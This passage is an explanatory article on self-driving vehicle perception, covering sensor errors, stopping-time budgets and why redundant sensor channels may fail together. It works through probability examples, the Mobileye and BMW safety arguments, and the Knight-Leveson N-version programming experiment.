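# Redundancy, temporal filtering and fallback in autonomous driving: the safety assumptions and when they fail

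## How a self-driving system perceives the road, and which errors are dangerous

A self-driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that drives a road vehicle with no human at the controls. Many times a second, it perceives its surroundings, plans a path, and controls the steering and brakes. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, had driven more than 200 million driverless miles by the summer of 2026. Tesla's younger robotaxi fleet passed one million that September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

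Each system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times in which its makers intend it to drive. In September 2026 Tesla's robotaxis ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. in six cities where no safety monitor rode along. Waymo (2026) presented its newest sensors partly as a way to extend its domain to places with extreme winter weather.

Perception makes mistakes even inside that domain, so engineers add protections against them. Much of the argument that the vehicle is safe then depends on assuming that these mistakes are brief and that separate parts of the system do not make the same one together. Tracing how the system handles one pedestrian makes both assumptions easier to understand.

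### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 m ahead. The cameras record the pedestrian as a patch of colour and texture. Lidar fires laser pulses and measures the reflected light, producing a small cluster of points in three dimensions. Radar sends out radio waves and uses their reflections to measure the pedestrian's distance, angle and speed towards or away from the car. The data from one time step, typically a tenth of a second or less, is called a frame.

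A neural network searches the frame for objects and outputs each one as a detection, a box with a position, a size, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Each detection covers a single instant, so a tracker matches it with detections from earlier frames to maintain a track, the running estimate of where the pedestrian is and how they are moving. The prediction stage extends the track a few seconds ahead, which in this example puts the pedestrian in the car's lane. The planner searches for a path and speed that avoid the predicted positions, selects braking, and sends the command. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.3 s for the whole delay from sensor to brake.

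Each stage works with whatever the stage before it hands over. If the detector leaves the pedestrian out, a flawless planner will drive on.

### What each sensor measures, and what degrades it

Cameras supply most of the meaning in a scene, including the colour of a traffic light and the words on a sign. They measure distance only indirectly, and they perform worse in darkness, glare and sudden changes of light. Lidar measures shape and distance directly and works at night because it emits its own light. But fog and rain scatter its laser pulses, and some dark surfaces absorb them. Radar measures speed well and copes with darkness and most weather. But it has low resolution, and an echo that bounces off a wall on its way back can appear as an object that isn't there. The review *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that pedestrians reflect radar weakly, that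 radar is less sensitive to static objects, and that metal objects tend to cause false detections.

The three sensors only partly make up for one another's weaknesses. Fog degrades the camera and the lidar at the same time and for the same reason. Radar still works, but it is the least suited of the three to detecting a person.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts sensor faults by origin into hardware (a damaged lens, a laser losing power), environment (including weather), calibration (a sensor that has shifted, so its data no longer line up with the others'), software, and combinations of these. The international standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers parts that work as intended but cannot handle the situation, such as a camera facing a low sun. Possenti and colleagues also released a testing toolkit that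 injects faults in bursts, meaning unbroken runs of bad frames. This seems right, because mud on a lens does not come and go between frames.

### Which designs are on the road in 2026

The pedestrian example above describes a modular stack, which has a separate component for each step. The main alternative is an end-to-end network, which takes in raw sensor data and directly outputs a path or steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of this kind of system. Tesla scrapped its earlier modular stack. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, who said the old approach was easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla also uses no lidar or radar. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes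 how its Cybercab drives using eight cameras.

Waymo's design falls between the two. The company has merged many small modules into a few large models, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes their order. One network, the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects along with richer internal signals. A second, the decoder, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. A separate onboard validation layer then checks that path. Waymo can train the whole chain as one, but the chain still produces an explicit list of objects partway through, which software can check while the car is driving. A pure end-to-end network may have no such list.

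Waymo says pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo's head start, and that the debate remains open.

The number of sensors on a car is a poor guide to how many channels it has. A channel is a set of sensors and software that can detect hazards without the other channels. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars in its current design. If one network fuses all their data, though, a fault in that network affects how the system interprets data from every sensor. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) makes this objection to fused designs in general, arguing that overlapping sensors provide redundancy but not independence. Mobileye, a developer of driving systems, keeps a camera-only subsystem separate from a lidar and radar subsystem for this reason.

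### Kinds of perception error

A miss is a real object or danger that perception does not report, and a ghost is a reported object that does not exist. Perception can also detect a real object but give it the wrong position, speed or label. If it labels a pedestrian as a post, the prediction stage will predict that the pedestrian stays still, even if the reported position is accurate.

There is no universal threshold above which an error of position or speed matters, but *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) gives two working figures. A position error of about 1 m is enough to put a car in the wrong lane or a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb. About 3 m/s is the typical difference in speed between a standing pedestrian and a moving one.

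The direction of the error also matters. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) separate errors that overstate the risk from errors that understate it. A pedestrian who appears 5 m too close makes the car cautious, while one who appears 5 m too far away has much the same effect as a short miss. Ghosts overstate risk, and most of these researchers treat them as a comfort problem, with some reason. For motorway traffic at 130 km/h, Oboril and colleagues calculated that a one-second ghost could cause a collision with severe injuries only if the driver behind was following at less than 20 m. But some drivers do follow that closely, and some ghosts last longer than a second. Kaul and colleagues show one that persisted for 19 s.

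### Why most errors are harmless

Detection benchmarks mostly count errors without regard to their consequences, so a missed parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers a detector's score as much as a missed car 10 m straight ahead. A narrower definition is more useful for safety. Oboril and colleagues call an error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision, either by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or by preventing a necessary one. When the vehicle is following another car, the dangerous error is to perceive the gap as longer than the safe distance when it is actually shorter.

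Few errors meet that test. Kaul and colleagues ran three detection and tracking pipelines on two public collections of recorded driving, then calculated how hard the car would have had to brake for each missed object and how much each ghost object would have slowed it. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical event. The remaining share overstates the danger, because their filter for possible collisions does not account for lanes. In one collection, roughly 90% of the missed cars that scored as critical were not in the vehicle's path.

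Whether a severe miss can lead to a crash also depends on the surrounding traffic. Using 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways, Oboril and colleagues estimated that about 20% of severe misses would occur in situations where a miss could lead to a crash. They multiplied the error rate by the share of time spent in such situations, which is valid only if errors are no more common there than elsewhere. That assumption is doubtful, because a stationary vehicle ahead is one of the most dangerous things to miss and radar is known to be weak at detecting static objects.

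### The time left to brake

An error about an object that does matter becomes dangerous when it outlasts the time left to brake. For the car in the example, braking at a firm 6 m/s², the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 m

Every second of late detection adds 15 m, because the car covers that distance before it starts to slow. The 0.3 s delay inside the system adds 4.5 m, for a total of 23.25 m. The pedestrian is 40 m away, so 16.75 m remain to spare, and at 15 m/s that is 1.1 s. The longest tolerable miss is therefore

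(distance to the object − braking distance) ÷ speed − system delay

At ten frames a second, the detector could miss this pedestrian in eleven consecutive frames and the car would still stop in time. If the miss lasts 1.5 s, braking begins with 13 m left, and at 6 m/s² the car hits the pedestrian at about 8 m/s, or 30 km/h. Avoiding the collision would take a deceleration of nearly 9 m/s², close to the tyres' limit on a good surface.

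If the pedestrian is only 25 m away, the allowance shrinks to 0.12 s, or a single frame. A flicker that was harmless at 40 m now uses up the whole allowance, even though the detector is no worse.

Weast asked whether a sensor that detects an object in 59 out of 60 frames has failed. The answer depends on distance and speed. It also depends on how long each miss lasts, which an error rate doesn't measure. Oboril and colleagues compare two cases over 1,000 frames, one with a single miss of 500 frames and the other with 100 misses of 5 frames each. The error rate is 0.5 in both, but at ten frames a second the car fails to detect the object for 50 s at a stretch in the first case and for half a second at a time in the second.

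Losing detection of a vehicle for half a second is not always safe. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated motorway driving in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 s, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked late.

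### Two assumptions and four protections

The first assumption is that errors are transient, meaning they end within a few frames, before they can make the vehicle act dangerously. An error is sustained if it lasts long enough to get past the filter or use up the time available for braking. The second assumption is that errors in different channels or parts are independent, so the chance of two occurring together is the product of their separate chances. Mobileye uses this product to describe the chance that both of its subsystems will miss the same critical object.

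Four protections build on these assumptions:

- Redundant channels give the vehicle more than one way to detect a hazard, so that one can report what another misses.
- Filtering over time keeps a track alive through a few frames without a detection, and holds back a new object until several frames support it.
- A monitor is a separate component that checks the main system's output, such as the planned path, and can reject it.
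- Fallback is what the vehicle does once the main system is no longer trustworthy, usually a manoeuvre that ends in a stop (the minimal risk condition).

Which of them an error defeats depends on how long it lasts and how many channels have it.

| | Error in one channel | Error shared by all channels |
|---|---|---|
| **Brief** | None. The filter bridges the gap and the other channel still reports the object. | Redundant channels. The filter still bridges the gap. |
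| **Sustained** | Filtering over time. The other channel still reports the object, and the disagreement can trigger the monitor or the fallback. | Redundant channels and filtering together. The monitor fails too if it uses the same data, and then nothing triggers the fallback. |

If a vehicle has only one channel, any error in that channel affects everything the vehicle perceives, so only the right-hand column of the table applies. This is relevant to a US investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-supervised system. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, is examining whether the software fails to detect that poor visibility has degraded its cameras, and so fails to warn the driver. The investigation covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA has not yet established a defect, and the fallback in these cars is a human driver. But the suspected sequence, in which the cameras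 degrade and the system does not detect it, is the one in the bottom right of the table. In a follow-up request, NHTSA describes the conditions involved, glare, fog and airborne dust, as "relatively common".

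## How separate channels are meant to multiply safety, and how correlation undoes it

The argument for separate channels starts from a problem with testing. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a target for Mobileye's perception system of fewer than one safety-critical mistake per billion hours of driving, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The paper derives this target from the American rate of fatal accidents, about one per million hours of driving, and the assumption that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer.

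Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by driving and counting mistakes. A system that makes one mistake per billion hours on average still has a 37% chance of getting through a billion hours without one. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the target, a tester needs about three billion hours with no mistakes, because a system at the target rate has only a 5% chance (e⁻³) of going that long without one. One billion hours is what 3.3 million American cars drive in a year. At 30 mph, it is 30 billion miles. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would take fewer than 7 million hours at that speed.

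Recorded sensor data help a little, because engineers can replay them through each new version of the perception software instead of driving the whole distance again. But they still need the billion hours of recordings and a reliable account of what was on the road in each of them.

### Three subsystems and a vote

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed building three subsystems, each engineered separately and based on a different technology. Each subsystem classifies the current situation as dangerous or not, and the vehicle follows the majority. At least two subsystems must therefore make the same mistake before the vehicle misses a real danger or brakes for one that isn't there.

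Write r₁ for a mistake by one subsystem and r₂ for the same kind of mistake by another at the same time. Their argument needs something weaker than full independence:

P(r₁ and r₂) ≤ c · P(r₁) · P(r₂)

Here c is the upper limit on the dependence ratio, which is the actual chance of a joint error divided by the chance if errors were independent. If c is 10, two subsystems may fail together up to ten times as often as independent ones.

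Now suppose that each subsystem misses a danger with a probability of at most p in any hour. Three subsystems make three pairs, and each pair misses together with a probability of at most cp². Adding up the pairs counts a miss by all three subsystems three times over, which only makes the estimate more cautious. So the vote misses with a probability of at most 3cp². The same arithmetic holds for ghosts, and the chance of either kind of mistake is at most

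6cp²

With c = 1 and a target of 10⁻⁹, p has to be 1.29 × 10⁻⁵, or one mistake in about 77,000 hours. Each subsystem therefore needs about 10⁵ hours of test data instead of 10⁹, and engineers can test each one separately. Requiring 95% confidence triples both figures, so the relative saving stays about the same.

Weast makes the argument with two channels. A human driver has an injury crash about once in 50,000 hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Two independent channels that each failed at that rate would fail together at a rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, 50,000 times less often than either one alone. Weast estimates that a fleet of 100 vehicles could prove a failure rate of one in 10,000 hours for a single channel within a few months.

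Carmakers use the same reasoning. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away. In its worked example, whose numbers are only illustrative, a camera, a lidar and a radar take a majority vote on whether to brake for a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues estimate each miss rate as (misses + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), so that a sensor with no misses does not get a rate of zero. The estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and if the sensors miss independently, the vote fails with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Supporting the same estimate by testing the combined system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops instead of 1,000 encounters. Werling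 and colleagues call independence an assumption of this "first analysis" and later drop it.

### The time hidden in the multiplication

Weast multiplies a mean time between failures of 10⁴ hours by another of 10⁴ hours and gets 10⁸ hours, although the product should be in hours squared. The calculation works only if each hour counts as a single trial in which a channel either works or fails, which implicitly assumes that a failure lasts one hour.

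Suppose two independent channels each fail λ times per hour and stay blind for d hours each time. Their blind periods then overlap about 2λ²d times per hour. With λ = 10⁻⁴, half-hour failures give 10⁻⁸ overlaps per hour, which matches Weast's figure. One-second failures give about 6 × 10⁻¹² per hour. If each failure lasts a ten-hour working day, say because a sensor has slipped out of alignment, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, twenty times the simple product λ².

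The assumption that errors are brief therefore supports the assumption that they rarely coincide. Multiplying the channels' hourly error rates overestimates how often short errors coincide, but it underestimates how often long errors do, even when the channels are independent.

### Reasons to expect near-independence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues never give a value for c, although the whole saving depends on it. They argue from physics that cameras and radar should make their mistakes at different times, because bad weather hampers cameras but not radar, and stray metal objects mislead radar but not cameras.

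Fog impairs both cameras and lidar, so the safety argument depends on the two sensors making different kinds of mistakes. In bad weather, a camera may tend to miss objects, while a lidar may tend to report objects that aren't there, because its pulses bounce off droplets. Since the vote counts these two kinds of error separately, the camera and lidar could both be wrong in the same fog without outvoting the radar.

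That argument is only partly convincing. Fog droplets reflect some of a laser pulse, so less of it reaches a pedestrian and returns, and the lidar can miss real objects as well as report false ones. The argument also covers only the sensors. Three neural networks can all miss an overturned lorry because their training data included none. Sensors mounted close together on a roof will also all lose sight of a child behind the same parked van.

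### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye now combines two channels instead of three. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone. In the production design, the camera subsystem is the backbone, and the radar-lidar subsystem is meant to lengthen the time between failures. Mobileye applies the product rule, multiplying the two subsystems' miss probabilities. It therefore estimates that each channel needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that fuses its sensors early (10⁴ × 10⁴ = 10⁸).

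Two channels, unlike three, cannot form a majority, so reducing one kind of error increases the other. If either channel can make the car brake, the chance of a miss falls to cp², but the chance of a ghost nearly doubles, to about 2p. If both must agree, ghosts become rare but misses nearly double. Mobileye's multiplication covers only misses, and the three-channel bound of 6cp² does not apply to two channels.

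*Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a slide presentation by Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, adds a third part to break the tie. A primary system proposes an answer, such as where the lane is, and a guardian, which is in effect a monitor, judges whether the answer is valid. If the guardian rejects it, a fallback system's answer replaces it. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state that if each part fails with a probability of at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability of the order of ε², as a majority vote does.

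The same slides include a toy problem that supports training the channels separately. Two of its three simulated sensors are easy to learn from, and the third is informative only once the network has learned to multiply three of its inputs together. Each sensor is wrong with probability ε. A single network trained on everything at once learns the two easy sensors quickly, then stays at an error of about ε for a very long time because it can't tell which of the two is right when they disagree. Training one network per sensor and then voting reduces the error to the order of ε². This is a good reason to be wary of early fusion, but the presenters made the sensor errors independent, and real sensor errors may not be.

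### Redundant and complementary sensors

The product rule also requires that each channel be able to perform the whole task by itself. Mobileye calls sensors redundant when each channel senses every element of the scene and builds a full model of the world independently. It calls them complementary when each sensor detects certain elements and the software combines these into a single model.

A simple way to check whether two channels are redundant is to switch one off. If the camera supplies the labels and the lidar supplies the distances, the car needs both, so their failure rates add instead of multiplying. With a 10⁻⁴ chance of losing each channel per hour, the chance of losing an essential input is about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The product, 10⁻⁸, would apply only if the car could drive using either channel alone.

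Real vehicles tend to have some of both. Neither radar nor lidar measures the colour of a traffic light, so in effect only the camera channel can detect a red light. Mobileye also adds redundancy within each channel. For instance, it detects vehicles both by pattern recognition in one camera's image and by triangulation between several cameras. This protects against a flaw in one algorithm but does little against low sun, which affects the images both methods use.

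In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) call redundancy "incomplete" when each sensor preserves a different part of the required information. They also check coverage in each direction, since a function can survive a fault overall but be lost on one side of the car. To combine several sensors, they multiply their shortfalls and subtract the product from one. This looks like the product rule, but they state that the result is an engineering score, not a probability, and that the formula does not assume independence. Their caution is worth copying, because reading such a score as a failure probability implicitly assumes independence.

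### What a small correlation does

To see how fragile the product is, give each channel an error indicator, a variable that equals 1 when the channel makes an error and 0 when it does not. The Pearson correlation between two such indicators, ρ, is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. If both channels err with probability p, the covariance is P(both) − p² and each standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Hence

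ρ = (P(both) − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p))

and, rearranged,

P(both) = ρp(1 − p) + p²

Dividing by p² gives the dependence ratio:

c = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p ≈ 1 + ρ/p

If one channel has made an error, the chance that the other has made one too is p + ρ(1 − p), which is roughly ρ when p is much smaller than ρ. A correlation of 0.01 therefore means that when one channel misses a pedestrian, the other misses the same pedestrian about once in a hundred times.

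Yet correlation is a serious problem for very good channels, because ρ is large relative to p. In the table, ρ stays at 0.01 while both channels improve.

| Error probability of each channel (p) | Joint error if independent | Joint error if ρ = 0.01 | Dependence ratio (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 101 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,001 |

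Making each of two channels ten times less likely to fail makes a joint failure a hundred times less likely if the channels are independent, but only about ten times less likely if their failures have a fixed correlation.

For the 2017 vote, with p = 1.29 × 10⁻⁵, the bound just meets the 10⁻⁹ target when c = 1. At ρ = 0.01, c is about 776 and the bound rises to roughly 7.8 × 10⁻⁷. Meeting the target would then require each subsystem to err no more than once in 60 million hours, so testing the subsystems separately would reduce the required testing by a factor of about 17 instead of about 13,000. To keep c at 2 or below, ρ has to stay below about 0.000013.

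The planned tests would not reveal the problem either. In 10⁵ hours, each subsystem at this error rate would miss a danger once or twice. Even if the engineers ran all three on the same recordings, the expected number of joint misses by any one pair would be about 0.013 at ρ = 0.01 and practically zero at ρ = 0, so almost every test campaign would end with none in either case.

ρ need not stay constant as the channels improve. It may fall if engineers remove shared causes first, but it can also rise. Suppose two channels each err with probability 10⁻³, of which 10⁻⁵ comes from a cause that affects both, so ρ is about 0.01. If engineers eliminate nine tenths of the errors peculiar to each channel but leave the shared cause alone, each channel's error rate falls by a factor of about nine. The joint error rate stays near 10⁻⁵, and ρ rises to about 0.09. A rise seems more likely than a fall,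 because disagreements between the channels reveal only the errors they don't share.

The damage from correlation also depends on how strict the safety target is. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires a mean time between failures at least as good as human statistics, and separately requires eliminating unreasonable risk. If human level is taken, for illustration, as the fatal-accident rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, three independent voting subsystems would each need p = 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, or one error in about 2,400 hours. At a correlation of ρ = 0.01, each would need one in 60,000 hours. That requires much more testing, but a company could do it. The same correlation would make it nearly impossible to prove that a system is a thousand times better than human drivers.

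### How much data correlated channels need

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, turned this into an estimate of data and money. They began with German traffic in 2019, when there were about 4 deaths per billion kilometres, or one per 250 million kilometres. Their best case makes generous choices at each step:

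- One labelled frame for every 10 m driven is enough, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
- A confidence of 95% is enough, which triples the data.
- The automated car has to be 10 times safer than human drivers.
- Perception may use up half of the total acceptable risk.

A direct test would need 1.5 trillion labelled frames. At the lowest estimated labelling cost, about €0.78 a frame, that comes to €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in that year. The worst-case estimate is about 15,000 times larger.

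Two independent channels cut the best case to 52.2 million frames. Labelling them at the same price per frame would cost about €40 million, which a carmaker could easily afford. With ρ = 0.01, the requirement rises to 36.9 billion frames, or nearly €29 billion, because P(both) is then almost exactly ρp. Each channel may therefore err only a hundred times as often as the whole system may, and testing a channel is only a hundred times easier than testing the system. In the same calculation, adding a third channel that is also weakly correlated with the others cuts the requirement by roughly another factor of ten, to about 5 billion frames.

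In these figures, the saving from independence depends on the unit chosen as a trial, which has nothing to do with how the sensors behave. Gottschalk and colleagues multiply error probabilities per kilometre. If they had multiplied probabilities per frame, with a hundred frames to the kilometre, the same formula would have given about 5 million frames for two independent channels. The estimate at ρ = 0.01 would hardly have changed, if ρ were the same for frames as for kilometres.

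Could a company simply measure ρ and show that it is small enough? Gottschalk and colleagues worked out what that would take. For the product rule to hold even roughly, ρ must be no larger than p, and for two channels p is the square root of the tolerable system error rate, p_tol. The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of trials N, as z/√N, where z is a constant set by the confidence level. Making z/√N as small as √p_tol requires

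N ≈ z²/p_tol

trials. A direct test needs about 3/p_tol at 95% confidence, and by their figures z² is about 2.7. So proving that the channels are independent enough takes about as much data as the direct test that independence was supposed to replace.

The uncertainty formula is a poor approximation for very rare events, but the conclusion does not depend on it. To show that joint errors are rarer than p_tol, a tester has to observe long enough for errors at that rate to have appeared. A joint error of two channels is the system failure, so the tester is counting the same rare event as in a test of the whole system. Any shorter test has to rely on outside knowledge about what makes the channels fail together.

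### The fog example

Weather can correlate the failures of channels that do not influence each other. Suppose two channels fail independently of each other within each kind of weather. In fog, which is present for 1% of driving hours, each misses a danger with probability 10⁻³ per hour. In all other weather, the probability is 10⁻⁵ per hour.

Averaged over all hours, each channel misses with probability

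0.01 × 10⁻³ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.99 × 10⁻⁵

and squaring that gives 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. The real chance of a joint miss has to be worked out within each kind of weather and then averaged:

0.01 × (10⁻³)² + 0.99 × (10⁻⁵)² = 1.01 × 10⁻⁸

The channels fail together about 25 times as often as the product rule gives. The correlation between their failures is only 0.0005, far too small to notice in ordinary test data. Fog accounts for half of each channel's misses and 99% of the joint misses.

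Excluding fog from the operational design domain removes 1% of the car's driving hours and cuts the joint miss rate a hundredfold, to 10⁻¹⁰, provided the car always recognises fog. If it fails to do so in one foggy hour out of ten and keeps driving, the joint miss rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, eleven times the clear-weather figure. NHTSA also suspects a failure to recognise degraded visibility in its investigation of Tesla's cameras.

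Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated the fog objection for ghosts. They argue that in heavy fog the affected subsystems will report that high speed is dangerous, the car will slow down, and an unnecessary emergency stop at low speed does little harm. Slowing down also helps with misses because it shortens the stopping distance. But this all depends on the subsystem detecting that its visibility is poor. If it reports an empty road with high confidence instead, nothing in its output will make the car slow down.

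### Why separately built versions share hard cases

Software engineers met this problem decades before self-driving cars. To make critical software more reliable, they commonly had several teams write programs to the same specification, without talking to each other, and let the programs vote on the output. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985) why separately developed programs generally do not fail independently, as many had hoped they would.

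Their model treats each program as a random draw from all the programs that a team might have written. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on input x, which measures how difficult that input is. Two teams working separately amount to two independent draws, so on any given input x both programs fail with probability θ(x)². The inputs themselves arrive at random in use. Averaging over them gives

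P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The term E[θ]² is what the product rule gives, and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty across inputs. Because a variance cannot be negative, separately developed programs will, on average, fail together more often than independent ones, unless every input is equally hard. Keeping the teams apart does not change this, because the model already assumes they are completely separate.

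In this model the dependence ratio is c = 1 + Var(θ)/E[θ]². The fog example has two difficulties, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, and their standard deviation is about five times the mean, so the ratio is about 25. The formula also explains why highly reliable channels are vulnerable to correlated failures. Once engineers have dealt with the ordinary cases, the difficulty is zero in most cases and very high in a few, so the variance is large compared with the square of the mean.

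Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). They let the versions come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The joint failure probability becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

and a covariance, unlike a variance, can be zero or negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the pair can do better than independence. Engineers call the deliberate choice of different methods forced diversity. A mixed pair is also never worse than the average of the two unmixed pairs, AA and BB.

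Suppose a camera channel misses at a rate of 10⁻³ in fog and 10⁻⁵ otherwise, while a radar channel misses at a rate of 10⁻³ near cluttered metal structures and 10⁻⁵ otherwise. Each hard condition occurs in 1% of hours, and the two never occur together. Each channel has the same overall miss rate as in the fog example, but both now miss together at a rate of about 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, three quarters of the product of their individual rates. If fog and clutter occurred independently, the product rule would be exact.

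This is the best theoretical case for pairing cameras with radar and lidar, and it is stronger than the word "independent" suggests. The benefit depends on which situations are hard for each channel. Some are hard for one channel but not the others, while others are probably hard for all three. For example, a pedestrian in dark clothing at night is hard for a camera to see, may return little of a lidar's light, and reflects radar weakly at any hour. Forced diversity removes the dependence that comes from channels sharing a method, but failures can still coincide when the pedestrian is hard for every sensor to detect.

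### Estimating errors within each situation

If the channels' errors are dependent because some situations are harder than others, one response is to group driving situations by difficulty and estimate error rates within each group. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes struggle to tell stationary objects from the background, so the two sensors are more likely to miss the same stopped car. Because a miss rate averaged over all traffic would hide this, they treat a vehicle stopped partly across the lane as a separate scenario and measure each sensor's miss rate in that scenario alone.

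Their illustrative budget allows the car to fail in one such encounter out of two million. Testing this directly would take about two million trials without a failure. They propose instead to re-enact the encounter 1,000 times on a test track, varying the vehicles' position, angle and speed as in real traffic. Since the obstacle is stationary in every trial, each sensor's measured miss rate already includes the difficulty that the sensors share. The equivalent in the fog example would be to test in fog, find 10⁻³ for each channel, and square it, which gives the right answer for foggy hours.

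Conditions within the scenario can still make some encounters harder than others, so Werling and colleagues run screening experiments on candidate factors such as rain and the angle of the stopped vehicle. They keep a factor with a weak effect, which statisticians would usually drop, if it affects several channels at once, because a small effect in the same direction on every channel can matter more than a large effect on one. They also consider dependence beyond perception. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detections and long braking distances tend to occur together.

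A small remaining correlation is more tolerable when the channels are less reliable and the system's claimed failure rate is less ambitious. In BMW's pedestrian example, each sensor misses between one and three times in a thousand. A correlation of ρ = 0.01 between every pair of sensors would raise the vote's failure probability from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to at most about 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about six times, compared with nearly 800 times for the 2017 vote.

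The method works only for causes that somebody has thought to list. BMW's framework trains its channels on a separately collected dataset for each sensor, to guard against one cause that is hard to see from outside. Gottschalk and colleagues tried the sorting idea on image classifiers, dividing the test images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were about them. The networks' errors were still correlated within the groups.

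## What measurements show about errors shared by networks and sensors

Eckhardt and Lee showed why separately written programs can be expected to share failures, but not how many they share in practice. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran the first large test, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. It examined N-version programming, in which separately written programs vote. Two separately written programs already controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and Swedish State Railways had signals that turned red whenever two programs disagreed.

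Knight and Leveson had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each write a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not weed out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a reference program that had already run on several million cases.

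The programs were individually reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.0007 and six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. The excess is larger when counted by pairs, because an input on which eight programs fail counts as 28 joint failures. Over all pairs, joint failures were about 36 times as common as the product rule predicts.

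The dependence varied widely between pairs of programs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program also failed on all of them, although less than one shared failure would be expected if the programs failed independently. Another Virginia program and another Irvine program shared 15 failures, compared with 11 expected under independence. A dependence ratio measured for one pair of channels may therefore be a poor estimate for another pair.

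About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0° or 180°, but several students checked for only one of these. This oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that some faults that caused joint failures had no obvious connection and were in unrelated parts of the programs, but were triggered by the same unusual inputs, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model.

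### The dispute over the 27 programs

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the result on casual methods. They said the programs were too small and poorly tested, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than any for which the UCLA group had published failure rates. The UCLA group had also counted identical faults, which does not test whether failures coincide.

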